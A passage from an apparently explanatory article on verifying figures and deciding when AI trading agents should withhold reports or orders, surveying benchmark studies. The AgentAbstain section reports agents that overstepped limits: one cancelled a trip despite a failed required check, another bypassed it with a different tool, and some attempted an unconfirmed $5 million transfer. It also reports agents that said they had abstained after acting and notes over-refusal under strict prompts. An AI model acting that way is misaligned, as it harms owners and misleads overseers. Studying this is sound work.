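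To find out why, Lee and colleagues split the filings into individual facts. Facts that put the headline results in context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. Restoring the missing context brought back the original judgment in 37% of the changed cases, while adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts did so in only 16% to 19%. So missing context was an important cause, but it doesn't explain most of the changes.

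The study compares each judgment with the one the model made from the full text, which may itself be a bad investment decision. It also tested caveats in company documents rather than provenance records. But labels such as "estimate" and "as of yesterday's close" are the same kind of qualifier, so a summarizer that has to save space is likely to drop them too. In the study, asking the summarizer to preserve context helped, but about a fifth of the judgments still changed.

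It is safer to have code add the label than to rely on the summarizer to preserve it. If the second agent's brief contains a reference to the record instead of the digits, the code can replace the reference with "9.7% (estimate, no price since yesterday's close)" wherever the figure appears, however short the brief is. The third agent should receive the record along with the text and treat any number without a record as unsupported.

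## Can software check a figure against its source, and what does the check miss?

A provenance record names the source of a number, but the record can be wrong. Software can test it by retrieving the source and comparing the number with it. Researchers have built most of these checkers for company filings, because American companies tag the numbers in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Each tag gives the company, the accounting concept, the period and the unit, so it supplies most of the binding.

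### Recalculating a ratio from a filing

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe a checker that decides whether to accept a model's numerical answer to a question about a filing. It works out its own value from the tagged data and compares the answer with that. Their worked example is a sum from Apple's income statement, but the same statement also provides the inputs for a ratio. Suppose an agent reports that Apple's gross margin, its gross profit as a percentage of revenue, was 46.9% in the 2025 financial year. The check would run as follows:

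1. A language model reads the question and writes a plan, which lists the inputs (gross profit and revenue), the period, the units and the formula.
2. A program ties each input to a tagged fact that matches in concept, period and unit. It takes the value from the tagged fact and not from the model. Gross profit is $195,201 million and revenue is $416,161 million.
3. The program confirms the formula from something other than the agent's answer. It can use the question, the sums that the filing declares in its tags, a list of standard definitions that the researchers compiled, or the text of the filing. The declared sums only add and subtract, so the formula for a margin has to come from elsewhere.
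4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations and inequalities can all hold together, recalculates the ratio and compares it with the answer.

The result is 195,201 / 416,161 = 46.905%. VeriFin allows a difference of half a unit in the last reported digit, which is 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal. Since

|46.905 − 46.9| = 0.005 ≤ 0.05

the answer passes. If the agent had used the 2024 figures by mistake, it would have reported 46.2%, and the check would have rejected this because it is 0.7 points too low. If the program can't find an input or confirm a formula, it abstains.

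Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions about the annual reports of 28 American companies. The answer to each is a total, such as operating expenses, that the researchers had removed from the evidence so that a model had to calculate it. They added 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, two existing collections, and had six models answer all the questions. VeriFin accepted none of the answers known to be wrong.

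VeriFin checked a weaker model's answers much better than a language model judge did. When Qwen3-30B answered the 600 questions, the judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The benefit is less clear for a stronger model. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers, but it also rejected 37 correct ones. In one of those cases, it checked an answer for 2025 against facts for 2026, and in another it confused the net value of a company's property and equipment with the gross value. A language model still interprets the question in the first step, and if it misreads the question, the solver checks the answer against that misreading. A wrong answer could pass if the model that answers and the model that plans the check misread the question in the same way.

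The 600 questions also suit the method unusually well, because the researchers built them from the declared sums that VeriFin uses to confirm formulas. VeriFin abstained on fewer than 3% of them, compared with 18% to 51% of the questions in the other two collections, depending on the model and collection. In several cases the filing contained the right values, but the program couldn't connect them with the concept in the question. The perfect record also includes some small samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers, too few to rule out a true accuracy as low as 69%.

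VeriFin treats the tags as correct, but companies can make mistakes in those too. *AUDITFLOW* (2026) describes a system that looks for such mistakes by checking a tagged value against other values in the same filing and against the accounting rules for that tag.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

VeriFin checks the answer to a single question, but an agent's report may contain dozens of claims. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits each answer into individual claims and sorts them into six types, including stated values, dates, comparisons and calculated figures. The type determines the check. For a stated value, the software compares the number, unit, period and entity with the cells of a table in the filing. For a calculated figure, it chooses one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs and recalculates, allowing a difference of 0.5%. It labels each claim supported, contradicted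 or unverifiable.

FinGround tested its detector on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now old models. The detector reached an F1 score of 91.4%, a measure that combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. Calculated figures were wrong more often than any other type of claim, in 28.4% of cases.

The detector was much worse at small errors. It caught 71.4% of 50 false values that were within 5% of the truth. Such errors matter near a trading limit. If the agent in the example portfolio reports that the 400 shares make up 9.97% of the total and the true figure is 10.01%, the report is off by only 0.4%. A check with a tolerance of 0.5% would accept it, even though the owner's rule requires a sale. The tolerance has to shrink as a figure approaches a limit, or the software has to apply the rule to its own recalculated value.

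Guo and colleagues also had 24 analysts at one firm use the system for four weeks. The analysts most valued its explanations of conflicts, for example that the source gives $4.2 billion and the answer gives $4.8 billion. They reported 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculated figures. The pilot had no control group, and the analysts could report only the misses they noticed.

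FinGround can also rewrite claims that fail, but 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error. It has a mode that only removes failed claims, which would be safer for an agent that places orders.

FinGround gives each claim one label, and that label is the same whether an agent copies a number wrongly or copies it correctly from the wrong company's accounts. The two errors need different remedies, because a simple text comparison catches only the copying error.

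### Value, binding and support

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, separated these errors by giving three verdicts on every number in an agent's report:

| Verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Value | The digits match the number at the cited source, or the arithmetic on the agent's inputs is correct |
| Binding | The number refers to what the claim says it does, in entity, concept, period, unit and scope |
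| Support | The source is a primary filing that no later version has replaced, and it backs both the number and its binding |

The value check ignores whether a figure is in thousands or millions. If a filing gives $542 and the agent reports "$0.54 million", the claim passes the value check because the digits match, but fails the binding check because the unit is wrong.

NumTrace has 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The researchers saved a fixed copy of the documents so that the answers could not change. Of the questions, 120 are about financial statements and 200 are about deferred compensation, which is pay that executives have earned but will receive later. The other 220 are about Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings.

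The meaning of a number on Form 13F depends on rules that don't appear beside it. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since. An amendment may replace the earlier list of holdings or add to it. Affiliated firms may file separate reports, and the form's instructions determine which of their holdings count toward a group total.

One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The group's total, which includes shares from three firms' reports, is 2,854,645, more than 11,000 times as many.

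The 256 passes on value because the agent copied it exactly. It fails on binding because the entity and the scope are wrong, and on support because a single firm's holding is not evidence for the group's total. The error began when the model chose that line of the filing as the answer, and the later steps passed it on. A program that looks for the number in the tool outputs, as Kaynar and colleagues' program did, would find it and accept the claim.

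The other parts of a binding can go wrong in the same way:

| Wrong part | What the agent reported | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million, as all its debt due within a year | $4,955 million |
| Period | Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt from a first-quarter report, $7,832 million, as the figure for the end of the financial year | $9,227 million |
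| Unit | A balance of $542 at JPMorgan as "$0.54 million" | $542 |

A claim can fail on binding even when its number is correct. One agent said that a rule in force in 2022 let Apple's executives defer at most 50%, but it took the figure from the company's statement for 2024. The limit happened to be the same in both years. Across the three agents, 37 claims had the wrong binding but matched the right answer.

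### Results for three agents

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model searched the documents, quoted the lines it needed, chose the formulas and wrote a short report with citations. The software ran the searches and did the arithmetic.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
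| Pass on value (%) | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Pass on binding (%) | 93.8 | 94.7 | 84.6 |
| Pass on support (%) | 92.4 | 93.2 | 78.1 |
| Pass on value but fail on binding (%) | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| The same errors as a share of all failing claims (%) | 81.8 | 77.2 | 67.5 |
| Group totals that pass on binding (%) | 48.5 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

These agents rarely copied a number wrongly. Most of their failures were correct numbers attached to the wrong thing, which Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account" errors. If *V* is 1 for a claim that passes on value and 0 otherwise, and *B* is the same for binding, the rate of these errors among *N* claims is

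*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *V*(1 − *B*)

For Claude Opus 5.5, this is 90/1,454, or 6.2%. Calculating it requires both verdicts for each claim, because the overall pass rates aren't enough. Suppose 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding. The number of claims that attach a correct number to the wrong thing is zero if the same ten claims fail both checks, and ten if no claim fails both.

The share among failing claims is high partly because the definition of a right number in the wrong place includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. For example, one question asked how much the value of Jefferies Financial Group's largest position had changed. DeepSeek correctly calculated a rise of $243.54 million in the firm's Alphabet shares, but the largest position was a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which had gained $70.7 million. Many people would call this a wrong answer. If claims whose only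 binding fault was of this kind are excluded, the shares fall to 72% for Claude, 62% for GPT and 54% for DeepSeek, still more than half.

Group totals make up 11% of the questions but 44% of the errors of this kind, and in half of those errors the agent gave one firm's holding as the total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Prudential held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, which was the holding of one firm in the group, Jennison Associates. The whole group held 28,526,203. A reader might question a holding of 256 shares, but 23 million looks plausible. When the question asked for one firm's position on the same form, 88% to 100% of claims passed on binding.

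### How reliable the NumTrace results are

All of these percentages come from an automatic scorer, and an early version made serious errors. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, without any change to Claude's reports. Many of the first alarms from any checker of this kind will probably be false.

After the fixes, a financial analyst compared 360 sampled claims with the filings. After adjustment for the sampling method, about 20% of the scorer's fail verdicts on binding were wrong, as were about 5% of its pass verdicts. These errors largely offset each other, so the overall pass rate on binding was 88.0% according to the analyst and 90.6% according to the scorer. The analyst had seen labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced some of the judgments.

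The review strengthens the main finding. The analyst judged 26 of the 31 claims that the scorer had failed on value to be correct, so the agents copied numbers wrongly even less often than the table suggests. The scorer passed too many claims about group totals. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled claims that the scorer had passed on binding, and accepted only one of the 59 that the scorer had failed.

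The exact rates for group totals are also uncertain because the 60 questions involve only nine groups. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range for Claude's pass rate was 29% to 68%. Agents clearly struggle with these questions, but nine groups are too few to show that they generally fail more than half the time.

These results also don't support a ranking of the models. Claude declined to give 17.4% of the requested figures and GPT declined 17.8%, while DeepSeek declined only 3.3%. A model that skips the hardest questions will have a higher pass rate on the rest. The scorer also left 36.8% of Claude's claims unscored, compared with 4.3% of GPT's and 20.8% of DeepSeek's, mostly because it couldn't identify a number in the cited passage.

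Some errors may come from the search step, which was the same for every agent. An agent could write up to six keyword queries, each returning five passages, and couldn't open documents any other way. In a separate test with standard queries, the search found all the necessary evidence for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. An agent that reported one firm's shares as a group total may never have seen the other firms' filings. It should still have said that the total was incomplete, but an agent that can keep searching might do better. The researchers ran each question once and didn't test other designs.

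A larger obstacle to using these checks is that the scorer is given the right answers. A working agent's software would have to work out the correct binding from the filing and the reporting rules alone. Zhu and colleagues propose this as the next step but have not tested it.

### Telling the checker what each field means

One alternative is to have a second model judge whether a number answers the question. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about Indian mutual funds. Three models first answered questions using a tool that returned a single, vaguely named figure. One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus what they took out. The tool returned a field called `growth` with the value 84,955. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees (about 850 billion), but the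 field held the change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market gains. The actual inflow was 29,329 crore.

GPT-6.1 Sol then judged 162 such answers. Of these, 96 were wrong, including 44 that put the user's label on a figure that measured something else. Another 61 were acceptable. The researchers varied what the judge could see:

| What the judge received | Wrong labels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers accepted (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
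|---|---|---|---|
| The intended meaning of the question | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| The intended meaning and the data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| The intended meaning, the data and a description of each field | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| The data only | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| The data and a description of each field | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Showing the judge the data made it accept 43 wrong answers instead of 18, presumably because the number in the answer matched the number in the data. The descriptions corrected this by showing what the number measured.

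The last row is the most realistic, because a judge in use isn't given the user's intended meaning. The judge in that row identified most of the wrong labels but still accepted 42 wrong answers. In these, the question was vague and the answer was based on one possible meaning without stating which, such as the return on a single investment when the user had been investing every month. The answer fit the question as written, so the judge had no basis for rejecting it.

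Most of the models that wrote these answers were old, and the researchers used illustrative fund figures. Another model decided which answers were wrong, although a person with financial training largely agreed with it on a sample of 50. Still, the result fits NumTrace well, and the remedy takes little work. A developer can describe a field once, for example by stating that `price` means the last trade on Nasdaq in US dollars, and give that description to both the agent and the checker.

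A clear field name doesn't always prevent the error. When Yadav and colleagues renamed the fields for three small models, wrong labels fell from 42 to 10 of 54 answers where the record concerned a different company, fund or method. They fell only from 59 to 57 of 72 where the figure was closely related to the one in the question. The last trade, the closing price and a buyer's offer are also closely related, so a trading agent may confuse them even if the payload labels each one correctly.

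### Why live prices are harder to check

A published filing stays available unchanged even if the company later corrects it, so a checker can find the same number with the same tag a year later. But a share price changes while the agent is working, and no public standard requires price services to describe it as fully as an XBRL tag describes a line in a company's accounts.

Copying a live price correctly is easy once the agent has it. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a Mistral model with no data gave ten share prices that were off by an average of 210%, and its prices for Alphabet and Amazon matched levels from before their share splits. With the live quotes, it reproduced all ten exactly. Ten prices are a tiny sample, but the result agrees with NumTrace's high pass rates on value.

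Knowing what the price refers to is harder. The data service behind *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test of language models as traders, uses the latest available trade or quote as the "current price". If a day's closing price is missing, it substitutes the best available price from that day. These choices may be reasonable, but the model can receive several quantities under similar names.

The LiveSearch benchmark shows how hard it is to define the correct price. Wang and colleagues re-ran their 109 questions on three consecutive days in September 2026, and the right answer changed at least once for 76 of them. They excluded data that changes by the minute, because two runs on the same day would have produced different answers. They also had to define "latest". On Monday, 14 September, the latest American data came from Friday, the last completed trading day. For a rarely traded Hong Kong share,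 the latest session was the last day the share had traded, but agents reported a more recent day with no trades. Agents also gave wrong adjusted prices, which account for past splits and dividends, because websites calculate the adjustment differently.

The tolerance is also hard to set when prices are moving. Suppose the agent fetches a price of $48.00, and 20 seconds later the checker fetches it again and gets $48.07. VeriFin's rule allows a difference of half a unit in the last digit, which here is half a cent, so it would reject a correct report. If the operator allows 1% instead, the check will also accept yesterday's close if the price has moved less than 1% since then.

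It is better to save the payload when it arrives and check the report against that copy. The software can then require an exact match for the $48.00 and recalculate the 9.6% from the price and holdings the agent used. This confirms only that the agent reported what the service returned. A wrong price would still pass unless the software also compared it with another feed.

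## When should an agent withhold a figure or an order?

When a figure fails its checks, the agent can leave it out of its report, refrain from placing an order, or do both. Either counts as *abstention* if the agent also explains why.

An agent can sometimes make a decision even when a figure is missing. Suppose today's price is missing, but the example account holds only 150 of the shares instead of 400. They would exceed 10% of the portfolio only if the price had jumped from $48.00 to about $134 overnight. The agent can't report what the holding is worth, but it can decide that no sale is needed. With 400 shares, the agent can still report its labeled estimate of about 9.7%, but that is too close to the 10% limit for it to decide whether to sell.

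Withholding an order also carries risk, because the owner keeps the shares. If the price is really $52.00, the 10% rule requires a sale of 13 shares. If the agent keeps them and the price then falls by 20%, the owner loses another $135. A missed sale could cost far more under a rule meant to limit losses in a falling market.

### Rules fixed in advance

An operator can settle many of these cases in advance, starting with a list of the inputs each action requires. For the sale in the example, the list would contain the current price, the number of shares, the value of the other assets and confirmation that the market is open. The software that forwards orders to the broker would reject the sale if any of these were missing. A report can be more flexible, since it can give the available figures and state which ones are missing.

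Each use of a price also needs its own freshness limit. The limits below are only illustrations:

| Use of the price | Freshness limit | If the price is older |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report | Last close of the month | Report it with its date |
| Daily check of the 10% limit | 15 minutes | Fetch it again, then ask the owner |
| Alert after a sudden fall | 1 minute | Tell the owner that monitoring has stopped |
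| Order at the market price | A few seconds | Send no order |

When a required check fails, the agent should stop, but models don't reliably do so. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In one task, the instructions allowed agents to cancel a trip only if a specific tool verified the traveler, but the tool always returned an error. Of the seven models whose behavior the paper describes, only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped. GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, got an error each time and canceled the trip anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the traveler with a different tool instead and then canceled. This is a single task, but it shows why the software should enforce the rule instead of leaving it to the prompt.

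The agent can also ask the owner. To be useful, the question should state what is missing and what would change the decision, for example that the holding is over the limit if the shares trade above $50.22. The owner may not see the question in time, so the operator has to set a default in advance, such as placing no order if there is no reply by 3 pm.

### Ordering, holding or asking

Simple arithmetic can help the operator choose among these options. Let *P* be the chance that the missing price is above $50.22, so that the holding has breached its limit. Let *N* be the cost of a needless order, *W* the cost of wrongly holding and *A* the cost of asking the owner. The expected losses are:

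- Order: (1 − *P*) × *N*
- Hold: *P* × *W*
- Ask: *A*

The last line assumes that the owner replies in time and chooses correctly. Holding is then cheaper than asking if *P* < *A*/*W*, and ordering is cheaper than asking if *P* > 1 − *A*/*N*.

Suppose a needless order costs $100 in fees, taxes and lost gains, failing to place a needed order costs $300, and asking the owner takes $10 worth of their time. The agent should hold if *P*, the probability that the order is needed, is below 3.3%, place the order if *P* is above 90%, and ask if it is in between.

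An operator can estimate *P* from the share's past price moves. The price has to rise 4.63% from yesterday's close to reach $50.22. If overnight moves roughly follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of *s* percent, then

*P* = 1 − Φ(4.63/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For a calm share and a more volatile one, this gives:

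| Spread of overnight moves | *P* | Order | Hold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | $99 | $3 | $10 |
| 4% | 12.4% | $88 | $37 | $10 |

Holding is cheapest for the calm share, and asking is cheapest for the volatile one. The cheapest choice changes at a spread of about 2.5%. An estimate of *P* far from that point doesn't have to be precise. In the second row, for example, asking would still be cheapest if the true chance were 5% or 30%.

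Near the threshold, a small change in the estimated price can change the agent's best choice. If the share's industry has risen 1% this morning, the best guess for the price is $48.48. With the same 2% spread around that guess, *P* rises to 3.6%, and asking, at $10.00, becomes slightly cheaper than holding, at $10.85.

The normal distribution also underestimates how often large price moves happen. A distribution with heavier tails and the same 2% spread (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom) gives a *P* of about 1.5%, which doesn't change the decision. Prices also don't go missing at random, which is a more serious problem. Trading may have stopped because of news about the company, and the price is then likely to move more than usual. An operator might therefore use the 4% spread whenever the price is missing, even for a share that normally has a spread of 2%.

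If nobody is available to answer, the agent has to choose between ordering and holding. Ordering has the lower expected loss if

*P* > *N* / (*N* + *W*)

which is 25% with these costs. A share with an overnight spread of 7% would just pass that threshold, so the formula would recommend selling without a price. But the agent also needs the price to work out how many shares to sell, and the cost of a needless order depends on that number. An operator can reasonably forbid orders without a verified price, whatever the formula recommends.

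The same reasoning can set a freshness limit. Suppose the share's price has a spread of 2% over one trading day, and the spread grows with the square root of the time since the last known price. If that price was $48.00, *P* reaches 3.3% after about a day and a half of trading. If it was $50.00, which is 0.44% below the threshold, *P* reaches 3.3% in less than six minutes. A single freshness limit for the daily check would therefore reject usable prices on most days and accept prices that are too old on days when the holding is close to its limit.

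### Can the model estimate *P* itself?

A language model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of *P*. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. After each event, someone must rule on the outcome so the exchange can pay the winners. Kota gave this job to three older or smaller models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Each received the same set of up to ten web sources and answered yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

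| Agreement among the models | Average confidence | Questions | Majority answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | High | 563 | 97.87 |
| All three agreed | Low | 415 | 75.42 |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.52 |
| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.18 |

"High" means above the median of 0.91. Confidence was almost useless unless the models agreed. In the third row, the models' average confidence was above 91%, yet the majority was right only 57% of the time.

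The models also had no option to answer that the evidence was missing. One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, so none contained an actual index value from the period. All three models answered no because they had found no evidence that the index had passed that level. They could have given a low confidence, but they still had to guess yes or no.

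A trading agent could make the same mistake by concluding from an empty payload that the holding is under its limit. It therefore needs a third answer besides "over" and "under". Kota describes a working system, run by the prediction-market service UMA, that can return "Too Early" when it lacks evidence.

Asking a second model is a poor substitute for asking a person. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Meta model was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the three models read each other's arguments and revise their answers was less accurate than a simple majority vote, with 76.1% of final answers correct compared with 82.9%. In the S&P 500 case, the models agreed, so a rule that refers only disagreements to a person would not have referred it.

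Kota's figures can nevertheless show what it is worth to refer some questions to a person. Suppose every wrong answer costs $300, and a person who is always right charges $10 per question:

| Questions the models settle alone | Share of all questions (%) | Accuracy on those (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 82.9 | $51.21 |
| Those on which all three agree | 82.3 | 88.3 | $30.55 |
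| Those with agreement and high confidence | 47.4 | 97.9 | $8.29 |
| None | 0 | Not applicable | $10.00 |

Referring about half of the questions costs the least, but it saves only $1.71 per question compared with referring all of them. Even that saving may be too high, because Kota chose the confidence threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions. Accuracy also varied by subject. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93.3% of the 30 questions about financial markets but only 58.0% of the 50 about companies.

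### How well agents abstain

The AgentAbstain test measures abstention in agents that can take actions. Liu and colleagues built an automated pipeline that generated 263 pairs of tasks and the 42 simulated software systems in which they take place. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but the agent should act in one, while a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask a question. An agent scores on a pair only if it makes the right choice in both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* can expect to get *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

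The 17 models got an average of 45.7% of the pairs right. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain.

The changes fall into eight scenarios. The trading examples in this table are hypothetical, since the test did not involve live trading:

| Scenario | Trading example | Average pairs right (%) | Best model (%) |
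|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The owner doesn't name the share to sell | 51 | 69 |
| Ambiguous request | "Tidy up my portfolio" | 39 | 53 |
| Contradictory request | Sell every share but keep at least 100 | 33 | 69 |
| High stakes without confirmation | Put the whole account into one share | 36 | 53 |
| No suitable tool | The owner wants a bond, and the tools trade only shares | 67 | 97 |
| Failure of a necessary tool | The only price service is down | 56 | 76 |
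| Conflicting evidence | Two services give prices of $48 and $55 | 28 | 40 |
| Risk discovered during the task | The shares turn out to be collateral for a loan | 55 | 74 |

Models were fairly good at stopping when they lacked a suitable tool, and worst at it when two pieces of evidence conflicted. If an agent has two price feeds, it is therefore safer to have a program compare the prices and block the order when they disagree than to expect the model to stop.

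About half of the tasks required a report and the other half an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Liu and colleagues found no sign that models were more cautious before an irreversible action. Models abstained correctly in 61.8% of the cases where they should have withheld a report and 58.5% of those where they should have withheld an action. An operator who wants stricter rules for orders than for figures therefore has to enforce them in software.

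In the last three scenarios in the table, the agent can discover the problem only by using a tool. In 74% of the runs where it failed to abstain, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem, and the agent carried on regardless. The evidence never appeared in only 23% of them, so more data would have prevented only a minority of these failures.

The failures also differ in how much harm they would do. In 19.7% of all the runs where the agent should have abstained, it went ahead without objecting. In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. If a trading agent did this one morning, it would place no order and send no message, and the owner could easily assume the holding was under its limit. In 2.6%, the agent claimed to have abstained, though in most of those cases it had already taken the action, and an owner who read that report might not check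 the account.

An agent can also appear cautious by luck. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal bank account without asking for confirmation. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held $4,825. A test that checked only the final balance would have recorded no harm.

Each model ran each task once in these results, and the margin of error on a model's score is about 5.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Another language model judged the agents' replies, although its verdicts largely matched those of human reviewers. The tested models are older than the strongest ones available in October 2026, and no newer scores on this test show whether the gap has closed.

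### Reasoning and prompts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason at length were worse at noticing when they couldn't answer. The test used 20 collections of questions. More than 35,000 of the questions had no definite answer, for example because they left out a necessary detail or because the facts had changed since the model's training.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions that called for abstaining, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average. They also did so less often in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When the researchers let one of the models reason at greater length, it solved more of the answerable problems but was no better at abstaining, and on one collection of questions it was worse.

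The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their answers. Sometimes the reasoning included the right warning, but the models still gave a definite answer. Some agents in Liu and colleagues' test also noticed a problem and carried on. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards confident answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that tests do too.

The 24% figure comes from two early-2025 models that answered questions without tools. It doesn't show that reasoning always makes agents guess more, and Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less when they wrote out their reasoning before each action. Later models also differ by family. Liu and colleagues found that the more advanced models in the Claude and Gemini families abstained correctly more often, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models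 got better at acting when they should but worse at abstaining.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, without causing many more needless refusals. But they doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in how models reason about uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues tested two such prompts on agents. The mild prompt let the agent ask or decline if it couldn't complete the request correctly. The strict prompt required it to check the request, the tools and the results, and to stop if any check failed.

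| Model and prompt | Acted when it should (%) | Abstained when it should (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no addition | 91.7 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mild | 86.8 | 65.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict | 84.7 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no addition | 86.9 | 43.0 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mild | 80.5 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict | 87.6 | 67.0 | 58.2 |
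| Claude Opus 4.7, no addition | 76.1 | 79.0 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, mild | 65.9 | 87.7 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 56.4 | 92.9 | 51.2 |

The strict prompt helped the two models that had acted too readily, but it made Claude Opus 4.7 worse overall. That model was already fairly cautious, and under the strict prompt it failed 44% of the tasks it should have completed. The researchers wrote the prompt with the eight scenarios in mind, so it may help less with problems nobody anticipated. An operator who copies a cautious prompt from one agent to another should test it again, especially after changing the model.

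### Scoring needless abstention

An agent that abstains too often is of little use, and its owner may start approving its requests without reading them. A test that contains only missing prices, like the status-line experiment, can't show whether an agent abstains too often, so it also needs cases where the data is sound.

Kirichenko and colleagues measure recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct. The models they tested generally had high precision, so needless refusals were not the main problem. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable, so a test with many missing prices would overstate the precision of an agent whose price service usually works.

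Liu and colleagues separate a model's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its general readiness to abstain. They use a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people recognize faint signals. If *H* is the share of should-abstain tasks on which the model abstains, and *F* is the share of should-act tasks on which it does so needlessly, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

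*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is zero. A higher *d′* means the model distinguishes the tasks better, and a higher *c* means it leans more toward acting. For Claude Opus 4.7, *H* is about 80% and *F* is 18.8%, which gives *d′* = 0.84 + 0.89 = 1.73 and a *c* close to zero.

The strict prompt left Opus's *d′* almost unchanged, at 1.77, but lowered its *c* to −0.65, so the model abstained more often without getting much better at distinguishing the tasks where it should abstain. Gemini 3 Flash did get better at this, with its *d′* rising from 1.49 to 1.90. DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the tasks about as well as the older V3.2 (a *d′* of 1.32 compared with 1.27) but leaned further toward acting.

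For a trading agent, the score should also reflect how rare missing prices are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 checks and the price is missing in 10 of them. At Gemini 3 Flash's rates in the test, the strict prompt would lead to about three more correct abstentions. But it would also raise *F* from 5.4% to 11.5%, adding about 60 needless questions among the 990 checks with sound data.

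At $10 per question, those 60 questions would cost about $600. The prompt would therefore save money only if each mistake it prevented cost more than about $190. Preventing wrong holds at $300 each would meet that threshold, but preventing needless orders at $100 each would not. The operator can replace these rates with the agent's own by running the agent on saved payloads, some with the price removed.

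## What if the data feed or the agent's record of its own holdings is false?

Even a complete provenance record can lead back to a false value. If the price tool returns $48.00 this morning while the shares actually trade at $51.00, the agent's report will be wrong but still match the payload. The agent's record of how many shares it holds can also be false, especially if it relies on notes saved after its last trade instead of checking with the broker.

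### Trading on false market data

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents $5,000 in a simulation that replayed October's prices for about 100 stocks in the Nasdaq-100 index and charged no trading fees. An *adaptive* agent chose which tools to call and when, while a *procedural* agent always followed the same steps of analysis, decision and order. The researchers falsified one part of the system at a time and compared the results with a run on sound data.

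In one test, the prices were real but the news was false. The adaptive agent earned 5.26% in the month, compared with 11.59% with real news and 7.81% without the extra news. It put up to 77% of its money into one stock, but it had put in up to 80% with real news, so the false stories made its bets worse but not much larger. The procedural agent earned 5.83% with false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but elsewhere they list its returns on sound data as only 0.91% and 0.99%, so its apparent resilience is hard to judge.

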